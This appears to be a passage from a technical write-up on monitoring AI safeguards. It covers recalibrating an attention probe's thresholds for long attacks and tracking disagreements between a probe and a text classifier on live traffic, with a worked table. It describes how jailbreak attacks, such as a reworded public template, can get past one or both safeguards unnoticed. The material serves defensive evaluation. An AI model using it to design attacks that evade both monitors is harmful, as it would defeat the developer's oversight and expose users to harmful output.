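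After measuring the misses at the old thresholds, the evaluator should set new thresholds on harmless data from the new setting and measure again. The attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts while missing 88% of the long attacks, so its threshold may have been too high for long inputs. If long attacks still score higher than harmless long prompts, a separate threshold for long inputs would catch many of the missed attacks. If the two kinds of prompt get similar scores, no threshold will help and the probe needs retraining or a different design.

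### Monitoring live traffic

After deployment, the developer can run both safeguards on all traffic, with at least one of them only recording its verdicts. Each exchange is then flagged by both safeguards, only the probe, only the classifier, or neither, and the developer can count these four groups without knowing which exchanges are harmful. Suppose a million exchanges arrive in an ordinary week, and the next week has the usual traffic plus 500 attacks of a new type.

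| Verdicts | Ordinary week | New attacks bypass only the probe | New attacks bypass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Only the probe flags | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Only the text classifier flags | 800 | 1,300 | 800 |
| Neither flags | 998,100 | 998,100 | 998,600 |

If the new attacks bypass only the probe, the number of exchanges that only the text classifier flags rises from 800 to 1,300. Chance alone would typically move this count by about 28 a week, so the increase is unmistakable. If the new attacks bypass both safeguards, the 500 exchanges are added to nearly a million others that neither safeguard flagged. That count would typically vary by about 1,000 by chance, and by far more as the number of users changes, so the developer would see nothing unusual.

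A rise in disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but it does not show which safeguard is wrong. The extra 500 flags could be attacks that the probe misses, or harmless questions about a chemical accident in the news that the text classifier flags by mistake. Reviewers can find out by reading a sample, which is practical because the disagreements number in the hundreds or thousands. If they also sample the exchanges that both safeguards flag, they can estimate three of the four cells of the two-by-two table for harmful exchanges, but not the fourth, which counts the joint bypasses.

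Two safeguards can disagree less often because one of them has become less effective. Suppose the 500 attacks that only the text classifier catches come from a jailbreak template on a public website, and a reworded version of the template bypasses the text classifier too. The number of disagreements drops from 1,300 back to 800 because both safeguards now miss the 500 reworded attacks.

To measure joint bypasses directly, the developer needs exchanges that are known to be harmful. One way to get them is to send a stored set of attacks through the live system at regular intervals. If 3,000 such attacks in a month produce no joint bypass, the joint bypass rate for attacks of those types is probably below 0.1%. A sudden increase in that rate after an update to the protected model would show that the probe no longer works as it did. Stored attacks can't be used to measure the rate for new types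 of attack, so people still have to review a random sample of the exchanges that neither safeguard flagged.
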